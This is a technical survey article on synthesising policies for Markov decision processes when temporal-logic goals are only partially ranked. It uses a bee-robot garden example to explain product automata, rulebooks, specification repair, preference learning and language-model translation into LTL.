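# Synthesising policies that satisfy preferences over temporal goals in Markov decision processes

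## The planning problem and the concepts it uses

Preference-based policy synthesis automatically constructs a policy, or rule for choosing actions, for an agent that has several goals and cannot be sure of meeting them all. Chance affects the result of each action. The goals are temporal, meaning that they concern a whole course of events, such as whether one event happens before another or happens at all. A user ranks the outcomes, though the ranking may be incomplete, and the task is to find a policy that follows this ranking as closely as chance allows. The subject draws on automated planning, which looks for courses of action, and on formal verification, which proves that a system meets a specification.

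*Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2024) uses one example throughout, in which a bee-like robot pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids in a garden owned by a man called Bob. At each time step the robot moves one cell north, south, east or west on a grid, or stays put, and its battery lasts for 12 steps. It cannot pollinate in the rain. The weather starts dry, with a 0.2 chance of rain at the next step. That chance rises by 0.2 with every dry step, so rain is certain to begin by the fifth, and it lasts at most five steps. A bird moves at random around the south-east of the garden, and when it enters the robot's cell, the robot has to hide until the bird leaves. In a harder variant, the robot reaches the cell it aims for with a probability of only 0.7.

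Tulips have a shorter life than the other flowers, so Bob would like them done first. He distinguishes four outcomes:

- p1: tulips first, then at least one other kind;
- p2: daisies or orchids first, then at least one other kind;
- p3: tulips only;
- p4: daisies only, orchids only, or nothing.

Bob likes p1 best and p4 least, and he states no preference between p2 and p3. Reaching p1 takes at least 12 steps, which uses the whole battery, so a single delay by bird or rain makes it impossible. No way of flying reaches p1 with a probability as high as one quarter. The robot could try for p1 and often end with a less preferred outcome, or it could settle early for a good chance of p2 or of p3. To choose, it needs a comparison of ways of acting, but Bob has compared only outcomes.

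### Markov decision processes and policies

The usual model for such a setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state; a finite set of actions; and, for each state s and each action a available in s, a probability distribution P(s, a, ·) over next states. A state must include everything that affects what happens next. In the garden example, this is the robot's cell, its remaining charge, the bird's position and the weather.

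Each state also has a label, the set of basic facts that are true in it. The garden example uses three facts: t (the robot pollinates tulips), d (daisies) and o (orchids). A run is the sequence of states that the system passes through, and its trace is the corresponding sequence of labels. Labels deliberately omit detail, so two runs that reach the tulips by different routes in the same number of steps have the same trace. Bob does not care which of them occurs.

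A policy is a rule that picks the next action from what has happened so far. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) classifies policies as deterministic or randomised, and as memoryless or with memory. A deterministic policy always picks one action, while a randomised policy may choose the action at random. A memoryless policy uses only the current state. Memory matters for a ranking like Bob's. Suppose the battery lasted much longer than 12 steps, and the robot is pollinating daisies with plenty of charge left. If it has already pollinated the tulips, it has secured p1 and may as well stop. If rain held it up on the way and the daisies are its first flowers, it has only p4 so far and should go on to a second kind. Cell, charge, bird and weather can be the same in both cases, so the policy needs memory to make the right choice in each.

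Once a policy has settled every choice, only chance is left. The MDP then becomes a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities; *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses the term "induced Markov chain". Every finished run ρ now has a probability Pr(ρ), and so does every trace w:

Pr(w) = the sum of Pr(ρ) over all finished runs ρ whose trace is w.

A policy produces this distribution over traces, and any claim about the policy's merits must follow from it.

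A miniature garden with invented numbers makes the point concrete. It has four states: start, tulips, daisies and end. At the start the only action is to fly. This takes the robot to the tulips with probability 0.6 and to the daisies with probability 0.1; with probability 0.2 the wind holds it where it is, and with probability 0.1 the battery fails and the run ends. Over the daisies the robot can only land, which ends the run. Over the tulips it can land, or it can fly on, and then it reaches the daisies with probability 0.6 and runs out of charge with probability 0.4. Policy A lands at the tulips. Policy B flies on. Both are deterministic, and yet neither has a definite result:

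| Policy | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: land at the tulips | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| B: fly on to the daisies | 0.45 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Planning methods for deterministic systems do not work here. When actions have certain results, each plan produces one outcome, so a ranking of outcomes also ranks the plans. Minimum-violation planning, for instance, chooses which low-priority constraints to break when not all of them can hold, and it only has to compare one definite set of broken constraints with another. In a stochastic system, as Rahmani and colleagues observe, even a deterministic policy yields a distribution over outcomes, and a deterministic planner cannot compare distributions. Assuming that every action has its most likely result does not help. In the miniature example, that assumption would make B a sure way to achieve p1, although B achieves it in fewer than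 half of its runs.

B is clearly better than A because it moves 0.45 of probability from p3 to p1 and leaves p4 unchanged. Other pairs are harder to compare. If the small example also had an orchid bed, a policy C could head for the daisies and then the orchids, ending in p2 with probability 0.9 and in p4 with probability 0.1. B reaches the best outcome, p1, nearly half the time, but it has a greater risk than C of the worst outcome, p4. Bob's ranking of the four outcomes does not determine whether he should prefer B or C.

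### Goals as formulas over finite traces

To compute with goals like p1 one needs an exact language for them. Linear temporal logic (LTL) serves for traces that go on forever, and LTLf is its counterpart for traces that end. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, give the definition that the garden work relies on. Formulas combine the basic facts with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and temporal operators. Each formula is true or false at a given instant of a trace, and a trace satisfies a formula that is true at its first instant. Four operators suffice here:

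- Next, ○φ: there is a next instant, and φ holds at it.
- Until, φ U ψ: ψ holds now or at some later instant, and φ holds at every instant from now up to that one.
- Eventually, ◇φ: φ holds now or at some later instant. This abbreviates "true U φ".
- Always, □φ: φ holds now and at every later instant up to the end. This abbreviates ¬◇¬φ.

The end of a finite trace changes what these operators mean. The last instant has no next one, so ○φ is false there for any φ. *LeanLTL* (2025), which formalises several temporal logics in the proof assistant Lean, calls this operator strong next and also defines a weak next, which is true at the last instant. The meaning of □◇φ changes more drastically. On an infinite trace it requires φ to hold infinitely often, but De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trace it requires only that φ hold at the last instant.

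Rahmani and colleagues write Bob's four outcomes as follows.

| Outcome | Formula |
|---|---|
| p1 | (¬d ∧ ¬o) U (t ∧ ○◇(d ∨ o)) |
| p2 | ¬t U ((o ∧ ○◇(d ∨ t)) ∨ (d ∧ ○◇(o ∨ t))) |
| p3 | (¬d ∧ ¬o) U (t ∧ □(¬d ∧ ¬o)) |
| p4 | □(¬d ∧ ¬o ∧ ¬t) ∨ (◇o ∧ □(¬d ∧ ¬t)) ∨ (◇d ∧ □(¬o ∧ ¬t)) |

The formula for p3 requires the robot to pollinate tulips at some time and never to pollinate daisies or orchids. The part before U rules out daisies and orchids until the robot pollinates tulips, and the part after U rules them out from that moment to the end. The formula for p1 begins the same way but differs in what must follow the tulips. Because p1 uses strong next, a robot that first pollinates tulips at the last instant can satisfy p3 but not p1.

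If the robot pollinates one kind of flower at a time, every finished run satisfies exactly one of the four formulas. Rahmani and colleagues' formulas for p1 and p3 exclude each other, although they remark in discussing their results that p1 implies p3. However, a robot on its way to p1 satisfies p3 once it has pollinated the tulips, and still satisfies it if it gets no further. This makes p3 a natural fallback for an attempt at p1, unlike p2.

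### From a formula to a product

A formula describes whole traces, but a policy has to choose actions step by step. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) connects the two by reading a trace one label at a time. It has a finite set of states, an initial state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function δ that maps each automaton state q and label to the next automaton state. The automaton accepts a trace if it is in an accepting state after reading the last label.

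For every LTLf formula there is a DFA that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it. According to *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025), the size of this DFA can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Not every DFA has an equivalent LTLf formula. For example, a DFA can check whether a trace has even length, which no LTLf formula can express.

The goal p3 needs only three automaton states:

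- q0: no flowers so far;
- q1: tulips so far, and nothing else;
- q2: daisies or orchids at some point.

Doing the tulips moves the automaton from q0 to q1. Doing the daisies or orchids in either state moves it to q2, which it cannot leave. Only q1 is accepting, but a robot that has done the tulips leaves q1 if it flies on to the daisies. Whether a run satisfies p3 therefore depends on the automaton state when the run ends. Much of the literature instead uses co-safe goals, which stay satisfied once a finite prefix of a run satisfies them. In the automata for these goals, as in *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026), no transition leads out of an accepting state.

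The states of the product MDP are pairs (s, q) of an MDP state and an automaton state, and its actions are those of the MDP. Action a leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with probability P(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), where L(s′) is the label of s′, and with probability 0 otherwise. The end state has an empty label and does not change the automaton state. *Probabilistic Model Checking via Families of Deterministic and Unambiguous Finite Automata* (2026) defines the product of a Markov chain and an automaton by the same rule, so for a memoryless policy, fixing the policy first and then forming the product gives the same result.

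In the miniature garden, without the orchid bed, the product has 4 × 3 = 12 states, of which the robot can reach six: (start, q0), (tulips, q1), (daisies, q2), and the end state paired with each of q0, q1 and q2. A run satisfies p3 exactly when it reaches (end, q1). Take policy B and write x with a subscript for the probability of getting there from a given state. From the daisies there is no chance, since q2 is final, so x_daisies = 0. From the tulips the run ends at once with probability 0.4 and otherwise goes on to the daisies, so

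x_tulips = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4.

From the start,

x_start = 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × x_start + 0.1 × 0.

The third term accounts for the possibility that the wind may hold the robot at the start, where its chances are the same as before. Hence 0.8 × x_start = 0.24, so x_start = 0.3, as shown for p3 in the table of policies. Larger models need more equations of the same kind.

The construction turns a question about the history of a run into a question about reaching a set of states. A memoryless policy on the product chooses according to the pair (s, q), where q records only what the goals require from the past. In the original MDP, this corresponds to a policy with memory, which tracks the automaton state reached by the trace so far and follows the product policy's choice for the current pair. A single automaton can track several goals at once, and the increase in size is moderate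 in the garden, where the MDP has 10,460 states and the product has 36,649.

### Why every run has to end

All of this assumes that runs end. Rahmani and colleagues give the MDP a single end state that no action leaves, and they call a policy proper if it reaches this state with probability one. They assume that every policy is proper because many applications require a robot to finish its task in finite time and because LTLf goals are defined only for finite traces. In the first version of the work, *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (2022), Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu cite the limited battery or lifespan of real robots as a reason for this assumption.

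The assumption forbids policies that might run forever, but it does not limit the length of a run. In the miniature, the wind can hold the robot at the start for any number of steps, but the probability that it does so n times in a row is 0.2 to the power n, which approaches 0 as n grows. If the robot could also choose to hover at the start without using any charge, a policy of hovering forever would never produce a finished trace. All four outcomes would have probability 0, and there would be no distribution to compare with those of A and B. A modeller can rule this out by making the remaining charge part of the state and having every action use some of it. Tasks that are meant to continue forever, such as patrols, need goals defined over infinite traces and a different treatment.

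### Better, equally good, incomparable

Bob ranks outcomes by the relation "at least as good as". Every outcome is at least as good as itself, and if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z (transitivity). Kulkarni and Fu (2022), in *Opportunistic Qualitative Planning in Stochastic Systems with Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives*, note that exactly one of four cases then holds for any two outcomes x and y: x is strictly better, y is strictly better, each is at least as good as the other (indifference), or neither is at least as good as the other (incomparability).

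A total order ranks all outcomes in a single line from best to worst, whereas a partial order may leave some pairs incomparable. In the strict mathematical sense, a partial order also has no ties between different elements. This does not limit the preferences one can express over goals, since one can replace two equally good goals with the single goal "one or the other".

Incomparable outcomes cannot be merged in this way, which changes what a planner can conclude. Policy A ends in p3 with probability 0.75, and policy C ends in p2 with probability 0.9; both otherwise end in p4. If Bob were indifferent between p2 and p3, the two would form one middle rank, and C would be the better policy because it reaches that rank more often. Because Bob finds them incomparable, C's higher probability of avoiding p4 does not show that C is better, since C usually ends in p2, which Bob has not ranked against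 p3.

A preference ranking can have gaps for more than one reason. Kulkarni and Fu describe a cleaning robot whose user prefers visiting region B to visiting A, and E to A, but has said nothing about B and E. Asking about every pair becomes impractical when there are many outcomes, since 4 outcomes make 6 pairs and 20 make 190. Rahmani and colleagues use "inescapability" for situations where an agent must decide under time pressure with partial knowledge of the preferences, for example because it has lost contact with a server. They use "incommensurability" for outcomes that lack any common basis of comparison. Asking the user more questions can fill gaps caused by missing knowledge, but not gaps caused by incommensurability. The preference relation is the same in either case, so a planner that uses only this relation has no information about whether more questions would help.

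### How two lines of work met

Researchers first studied planning with preferences in the classical setting, where the initial state is known and each action has one certain result. *Planning with Preferences* (Baier and McIlraith, 2008) surveys languages for stating preferences over plans and planners that use those preferences to look for good plans. In *Planning with Temporally Extended Preferences by Heuristic Search*, Baier, Hussell and colleagues worked in this setting and compiled temporal preferences, written in the planning language PDDL3, into finite automata whose accepting conditions mark a preference as achieved.

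Probabilistic model checking developed separately. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, date its beginnings to the 1980s, when researchers who wanted to verify randomised algorithms found ways to compute the probability that a probabilistic program satisfies an LTL formula. The field later expanded from checking a given system to synthesising a policy that is correct by construction, and then to handling several objectives at once. Robotics has become a main application, for which Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) provide a tutorial in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*.

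Early work on preferences in stochastic planning with temporal goals assumed a total ranking. In 2021 Jie Fu dropped that assumption for plans of fixed length. In 2022 Kulkarni and Fu developed strategies that use opportunities to improve on the outcome already within reach, either with positive probability or with probability one. The garden example appeared the same year, in a method that compared whole distributions and did not limit the length of a run, but still required the user to supply the automaton. Li, Rahmani and Fu addressed goals with ranked sub-goals in *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (2023). The 2024 version of the garden work showed how to construct the automaton from ranked formulas and added two more ways to compare distributions. *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal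 Objectives* (2025) extended the product to two players, each with a ranking. The journal version of the garden work, Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu's *Preference-based probabilistic planning with partially-ordered temporal goals* (2026), has a second case study.

### The steps of the task

A complete solution goes through five steps, each of which takes the result of the one before.

1. The user writes down the goals and says which are better than which, leaving open what he or she cannot or will not rank.
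2. An algorithm extends this ranking from goals to traces, including traces that satisfy several goals at once, and encodes it in an automaton.
3. The designer chooses a rule for when one distribution over outcomes is better than another. For Bob, this is the step that decides between B and C, or declares them incomparable.
4. A solver forms the product of the MDP and the automaton and computes a policy that no other policy beats under the chosen rule.
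5. Someone checks the policy against the model, and the model against the world in which the robot will fly.

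## Choosing a form for the preference

A planner can use only what the user has written down, so the form of the preference matters. Bob ranks p1 best and p4 worst but does not rank p2 against p3. His ranking is a convenient test of the several forms in use because it is small and incomplete.

### Lists and weights

The least demanding form is an unranked list of goals. *Multi-Property Synthesis* (Weinhuber, Schnitzer and colleagues, 2026) takes such a list and computes which sets of goals an agent can achieve together whatever its environment does. It keeps only the maximal sets, which would become unachievable if any other goal were added, and the user picks one. A single computation finds them all, up to two orders of magnitude faster than trying one subset at a time. The method ignores probabilities because its guarantee has to hold in the worst case. In the miniature garden, the battery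 can fail at the start, so no policy guarantees p1, p2 or p3, and Bob would have nothing useful to choose from. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) relaxes the worst-case view with strategies that exploit the environment's observed behaviour.

A ranked list orders the goals from best to worst. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) uses a hierarchy of this kind, in which each tier is more demanding than the one below. Ordered disjunction, an operator meaning "this, or failing that, the next", expresses the same idea inside a formula. Bob cannot write his preference in this form because he has not compared p2 with p3. The list p1, p2, p3, p4 ranks p2 above p3, swapping them reverses that ranking, and merging them into one entry, "p2 or p3", makes them equally good.

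Another way to express a preference is to give each goal a numerical weight instead of a position in a list. In *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013) use a version of minimum-violation planning in which each LTL formula has a reward, and they look for the plan that earns the largest total reward from the formulas it satisfies. For example, a car may leave its lane to pass a parked car because the rule against collisions carries a larger reward than the rule about lanes. Since rewards add up, several minor goals can together outweigh a major one.

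Tůmová and colleagues assume a deterministic system, where only the order of the rewards matters if the outcomes exclude each other, as Bob's do. In an MDP, the obvious counterpart is the expected reward, which also depends on the size of the rewards. Suppose p1 has a reward of 10, p4 a reward of 0, and both p2 and p3 a reward of w. Policy B ends in p1 with probability 0.45 and in p3 with probability 0.30, so its expected reward is 4.5 + 0.3w. Policy C ends in p2 with probability 0.9, so its expected reward is 0.9w. B has the higher expected reward if w is below 7.5, and C does if w is above it. Bob's ranking is compatible with any w between 0 and 10, so the choice of policy would depend on an invented number. Weights also cannot leave p2 and p3 unranked, because any two numbers are comparable.

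Weighted goals can be combined with hard constraints, which every acceptable solution must meet. As Weinhuber and colleagues describe it, the work of Dimitrova and colleagues (2018) looks for a controller that meets a hard specification and, subject to that, satisfies soft safety requirements as well as possible. Hard constraints suit requirements that the system can always meet. If Bob made "never p4" a hard constraint in the miniature garden, no policy would satisfy it, because the battery can fail before the robot reaches any flowers.

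### Priorities and rulebooks

Some rules should take priority over others, however large the violations of the less important ones. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) gives each trajectory of a vehicle a violation cost for every rule, and prefers the trajectory with the lower cost on the most important rule where the two differ. The method is for cases where no trajectory satisfies every rule, perhaps because another driver has broken one. Since the planner then violates a rule deliberately, a supervisor or a verification system should approve the manoeuvre. Without approval, the vehicle performs a fail-safe manoeuvre instead.

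Rulebooks let a designer rank rules by priority while leaving some pairs incomparable. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) introduced them for self-driving cars. Each rule r assigns an outcome x a degree of violation r(x) ≥ 0, such as the time spent above the speed limit or the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies in a collision. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule r that x violates more than y does (r(x) > r(y)), there is a higher-priority rule r′ that x violates less (r′(x) < r′(y)).

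Censi and colleagues give an example in which a car meets an obstacle and has four possible trajectories. Trajectory a stops behind the obstacle, and b squeezes past it within the lane. Trajectories c and d keep their distance but cross the lane boundary, and d is longer than c. The most important rule is not to get stuck. Lane keeping and clearance come next, with no priority between them, and path length comes last. So b, c and d are all better than a, and c is better than d, but b is incomparable with both c and d. If a regulator later puts lane keeping above clearance, the order from best to worst becomes b, c, d, a. The opposite decision gives c, d, b, a. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a priority never overturns an existing strict preference between outcomes.

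A rulebook with two rules can reproduce Bob's ranking, where 1 marks a violation:

| Outcome | Rule T: start with tulips | Rule K: do at least two kinds |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | 0 | 0 |
| p2 | 1 | 0 |
| p3 | 0 | 1 |
| p4 | 1 | 1 |

With no priority between T and K, the definition puts p1 at the top and p4 at the bottom, and leaves p2 and p3 incomparable. The translation loses nothing, but it adds the assumption that Bob's ranking comes from these two concerns. The definition will rank any outcome he thinks of later by its scores on T and K, whether or not he agrees with that ranking.

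Rulebooks also distinguish incomparable rules from rules of equal rank. If T and K had equal rank, the definition would still leave p2 and p3 incomparable, but the designer could then merge the two rules into a weighted sum and so trade one violation against another.

The original rulebooks evaluate completed outcomes. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) extends them to planning by giving each rule a risk measure ρ, such as the average or worst-case violation, and a tolerance γ. A trajectory's score on the rule is then max(ρ − γ, 0). Trajectories within the tolerance tie on that rule, so lower-priority rules can decide between them. The extension compares trajectories that a vehicle fixes in advance while its surroundings respond at random. An MDP policy can respond to what happens, so ranking policies takes further work.

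### Repairing a goal that is out of reach

A user may have a single goal that even the best policy reaches too rarely. Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska (2016), in *Specification Revision for Markov Decision Processes with Optimal Trade-off*, let the user relax such a goal by allowing substitutions. In their introductory example, a robot must carry dishes from the common room to the kitchen without breaking them or entering the bedroom. An object partly blocks the direct route, which succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise ends in broken dishes. The user lets "bedroom" replace "common room" at a cost of 1, and "common room" replace "kitchen" at a cost of 10. The distance of a run from the goal is the lowest total cost of substitutions that make its trace satisfy the goal. The route through the bedroom succeeds with probability 1, at a distance of 1 from the goal.

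The method computes the best trade-offs between the probability of success and the expected distance, and the user picks one. In a simulation on a 10-by-10 grid, the robot had to visit three regions in a fixed order and avoid obstacles:

| Probability of success | Expected distance | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0 | visits all three regions |
| 0.88 | 1.9 | skips the region that is hardest to reach |
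| 0.99 | 4.0 | also gives up where a collision is likely |
| 1 | 5.7 | stays where it started |

The last row shows why the probability means little without the distance beside it. The user had assigned a penalty to a substitute for every region, so a robot that did nothing was certain to satisfy the relaxed goal, which is the goal the probability refers to. Computation is also a limit, since the size of the product can grow exponentially with the number of allowed substitutions.

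To use this form, Bob would ask for p1 and assign a penalty to each departure from it. If replacing the second kind with "no flowers" has penalty x, a run with only tulips has distance x. If replacing tulips with daisies has penalty y, a run with daisies and then orchids has distance y. The lower penalty decides between p3 and p2, so this form also removes the gap in his ranking. *Revision of Specification Automata under Quantitative Preferences* (Kim and Fainekos, 2014) repairs specifications more coarsely, by removing the least desirable goals until the system can satisfy the rest, and assumes that the system is deterministic.

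### A partial order on formulas

Bob can also give his ranking directly. Rahmani and colleagues represent a preference as a finite set of LTLf formulas with a partial order on them. Bob provides his four formulas and states that p1 is above both p2 and p3, and that p2 and p3 are each above p4. It follows by transitivity that p1 is above p4, while p2 and p3 remain incomparable. Bob doesn't have to invent numbers or comparisons, but this form cannot represent degrees, so he cannot express that p1 is far better than p2, or that a run nearly achieved p1.

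Every possible trace has to satisfy at least one of the formulas. If some traces satisfy none, Rahmani and colleagues add a formula that holds for exactly those traces. The user should rank this formula too, because otherwise it would be incomparable even with the best goal, and a policy that achieved none of the user's goals could count as undominated.

Bob's goals are exclusive, meaning that no run satisfies two of them. In a combinative preference, a run may satisfy several of the ranked goals. "Visiting A and B is better than visiting A" is an example, since any run that achieves the better goal also achieves the lesser one. Rahmani and colleagues allow such preferences and judge a run by the best goals it satisfies, ignoring any goal ranked below another that the run also satisfies. Users may not expect that, if the ranking contains only "visit A" above "visit B", a run that visits both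 is no better than a run that visits A alone. Under a sum of rewards, the run that visits both would be better. A user who wants credit for both visits has to add "A and B" as a separate goal. The alternative is to rewrite the goals as exclusive ones, but n overlapping goals can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations.

Recording unranked goals as equally good can introduce preferences that the user does not hold. Suppose Bob splits p3 in two and prefers doing only tulips within the first four steps to doing only tulips later. He still has no view on how either compares with p2. If his file lists p2 and late tulips as equally good, transitivity puts early tulips above p2. A planner would then give up any chance of p2 for the same chance of early tulips, although Bob never compared the two. Incomparability is not transitive, so if the file lists p2 and late tulips as incomparable, early tulips can be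 better than late tulips and still be incomparable with p2.

### Learning the preference from comparisons

People who cannot name their goals may still be able to judge examples. In *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rahmani and Fu (2025) start from pairs of traces. For each pair, the user says that one trace is better, that both are equally good, or that they are incomparable. The aim is to use these answers to recover a preference automaton, which is a deterministic automaton with a ranking of its states instead of accepting states. Each trace takes the rank of the state it ends in, so the automaton contains both the goals and their ranking.

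Rahmani and Fu prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any preference automaton with at most k states fits the answers. Checking a proposed automaton is easy, because it only requires running the traces through it and comparing their ranks. The problem is hard because it includes an older NP-hard problem, which is to decide whether some DFA with at most k states accepts every trace in a good set and rejects every trace in a bad set. This becomes a preference problem if all good traces are declared equal, all bad traces are declared equal, and every good trace is declared better than every bad one. A preference automaton with k states fits these answers exactly when a DFA with k states separates the two sets.

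Their learning algorithm avoids this obstacle by asking more of the data. It groups the traces that the answers make equally good and orders the groups. Then it builds a tree with one state for every beginning of a trace and merges states step by step, rejecting any merge that would give a state two ranks. This takes polynomial time. The result is the smallest automaton for the user's true preference, provided that the sample is characteristic, which requires four things:

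- the beginnings of the sampled traces cover every transition of the true automaton;
- for any two different states, the sample has a trace through each, with the same continuation, and the answers show that the two traces are not equally good;
- at least one sampled trace ends in each state;
- the answers settle, directly or by transitivity, every pair of sampled traces that the user finds comparable.

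Nobody can check these conditions without already knowing the true automaton. The guarantee also assumes that every answer is correct. Missing answers are another risk, because the algorithm treats two groups as incomparable when no chain of answers connects them, whether someone judged them incomparable or nobody asked.

Rahmani and Fu tested the method on Bob's ranking. They generated ten samples of random traces for each sample size. A program that knew the ranking, rather than a person, compared each trace with either a third or half of the others. The table shows how many samples out of ten were characteristic, and from how many the algorithm recovered the right automaton.

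| Traces in sample | Compared with a third: characteristic / recovered | Compared with half: characteristic / recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| 100 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 3 |
| 200 | 3 / 6 | 9 / 9 |
| 400 | 4 / 4 | 10 / 10 |
| 700 | 8 / 9 | 10 / 10 |

Computation took only 40 seconds for the largest samples, but the number of questions is the main obstacle. Comparing each of 200 traces with half of the others takes at least roughly 10,000 comparisons, and no gardener will answer that many, let alone without a mistake. By contrast, Bob could rank his four named outcomes by answering six questions. Rahmani and Fu suggest letting the learner choose its questions as future work, which might reduce the number needed.

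### Translating from natural language

Most users would rather describe their goals in ordinary language. Large language models can translate these descriptions into temporal logic, but a syntactically correct formula can still have the wrong meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports a system whose output was syntactically correct in 93.7% of cases and equivalent to the intended formula in only 27.8%.

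Stronger general-purpose models do better at translating English into temporal logic. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 5,900 English descriptions of 1,475 formulas. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 69.0% correct when the prompt included examples, followed by GPT-5.5 at 66.8%. Accuracy fell as formulas grew larger and more deeply nested, while the length of the English sentence mattered much less. Claude Opus 4.7 got 48.4% right on instructions for a robot moving between coloured regions, where the model also had to connect words with facts about the world. Computer-generated sentences like these can be stilted or wrong, and human reviewers had to rewrite 29.3% of the paraphrases.

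Language models also mistranslate requirements written by people. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o correctly translated 49 of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. In one case, it read "unless" as "not" instead of "until a condition occurs". In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six newer models 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each, and judged the 450 resulting formulas by hand. They are more optimistic, concluding that such models are becoming usable assistants for drafting formulas in a partly automated process.

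These tests score one formula at a time, but a ranking uses several. If each of Bob's four formulas had a 0.69 chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all four were right would be about 0.23. A subtle but plausible mistranslation of p1 is ◇(t ∧ ○◇(d ∨ o)), "at some point tulips, and later another kind". It omits the condition that nothing comes before the tulips, so a run with daisies, then tulips, then orchids would receive the top rank, although it belongs to p2.

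Bayat and colleagues guard against such errors by translating the formula back into English with fixed grammatical rules and asking the user to confirm the result. If the goals are meant to be exclusive, a program can also check, without the user's help, whether any trace satisfies two of the formulas. Here it would find that the faulty p1 overlaps with p2.

### Matching the form to the user

| The user's situation | Suitable form | Main risk |
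|---|---|---|
| Has goals but no ranking, and needs a worst-case guarantee | Unranked list of goals | Chance may rule out every useful guarantee |
| Can put all outcomes in a single line | Ranked list | Forced comparisons or false ties |
| Can say how much of one goal is worth how much of another | Hard constraints with weighted soft goals | Invented weights decide the result |
| Has many rules, some more important, and cares how badly each is broken | Rulebook | New outcomes get ranks that the user never considered |
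| Has one goal that is too hard to reach, and can name acceptable substitutes | Repair at a cost | Doing nothing may count as success |
| Can name the outcomes but not rank every pair | Partial order on formulas | No way to express how much better one outcome is |
| Can judge examples but not name the goals | Learning from comparisons | Thousands of questions, and no allowance for wrong answers |
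| Can describe the goals only in ordinary language | Machine translation into one of the forms above, with a check by the user | Well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning |

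## Turning a ranking of goals into a ranking of runs

Each run satisfies exactly one of Bob's four formulas and takes its rank. In many lists, though, the goals overlap, so a run can satisfy more than one. Suppose Bob had written three looser goals instead: T, do the tulips at some point (◇t); O, do the orchids at some point (◇o); and N, do neither. He ranks T and O above N and does not compare T with O. A run that includes both tulips and orchids satisfies both T and O, but Bob's ranking does not cover that combination. A planner therefore needs a rule that extends the ranking from single goals to sets of goals. Several rules are possible, and they give different results even in this small example.

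### Comparing runs by their best goals

Rahmani and colleagues judge a run by its best goals. For a run with trace w, they define these as

MP(w) = the set of formulas φ that w satisfies such that w satisfies no formula strictly better than φ.

MP stands for "most preferred". The goals in MP(w) are always incomparable with each other, because if one were better than another, the definition would remove the lesser one. (The 2024 text prints "at least as good as" where the definition needs "strictly better". Taken literally, that would empty every set, since each formula is at least as good as itself, but the worked examples follow the strict reading.)

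The rule for two traces is then:

w1 is at least as good as w2 if, for every φ in MP(w1), there is some φ′ in MP(w2) such that φ is at least as good as φ′.

If each run has a single most-preferred goal, the rule compares those two goals, so Bob's ranking of goals applies unchanged to runs. When a run has several such goals, every most-preferred goal of w1 must rank at least as high as at least one of w2's.

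This relation is transitive. If each goal in MP(w1) is at least as good as some goal in MP(w2), and each goal in MP(w2) is at least as good as some goal in MP(w3), then each goal in MP(w1) is at least as good as some goal in MP(w3). Two runs are equally good exactly when their MP sets are identical. Suppose w1 and w2 are each at least as good as the other, and let φ be a goal in MP(w1). Then φ is at least as good as some ψ in MP(w2), and ψ is at least as good as some χ in MP(w1). Distinct goals in MP(w1) are incomparable, so χ must be φ, and therefore ψ is φ as well.

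### Building the preference automaton

The rule compares traces, and there are infinitely many of them. A preference automaton makes the rule usable by sorting the traces into finitely many groups. *Nash Equilibrium in Games on Graphs with Incomplete Preferences* (Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu, 2024) writes the input in PrefLTLf, a small language that joins comparisons of LTLf formulas with &. Bob's original ranking becomes (p1 ▷ p2) & (p1 ▷ p3) & (p2 ▷ p4) & (p3 ▷ p4), where ▷ means "strictly better than". Constructing the automaton from this formula takes five steps.

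1. Translate each formula into its own DFA.
2. Run all the DFAs side by side as one automaton. A state of the combined automaton is a tuple with one state from each DFA, and reading a label moves every component at once.
3. For each combined state, find the formulas whose components are accepting and keep only the most preferred. This gives the state's own MP set.
4. For each ordered pair of states, apply the rule to their MP sets. If the second state is at least as good as the first, draw an edge from the first to the second.
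5. Group the states into strongly connected components, which are the largest groups in which edges lead from every state to every other. Each component is a preference class, and the edges between components form the preference graph.

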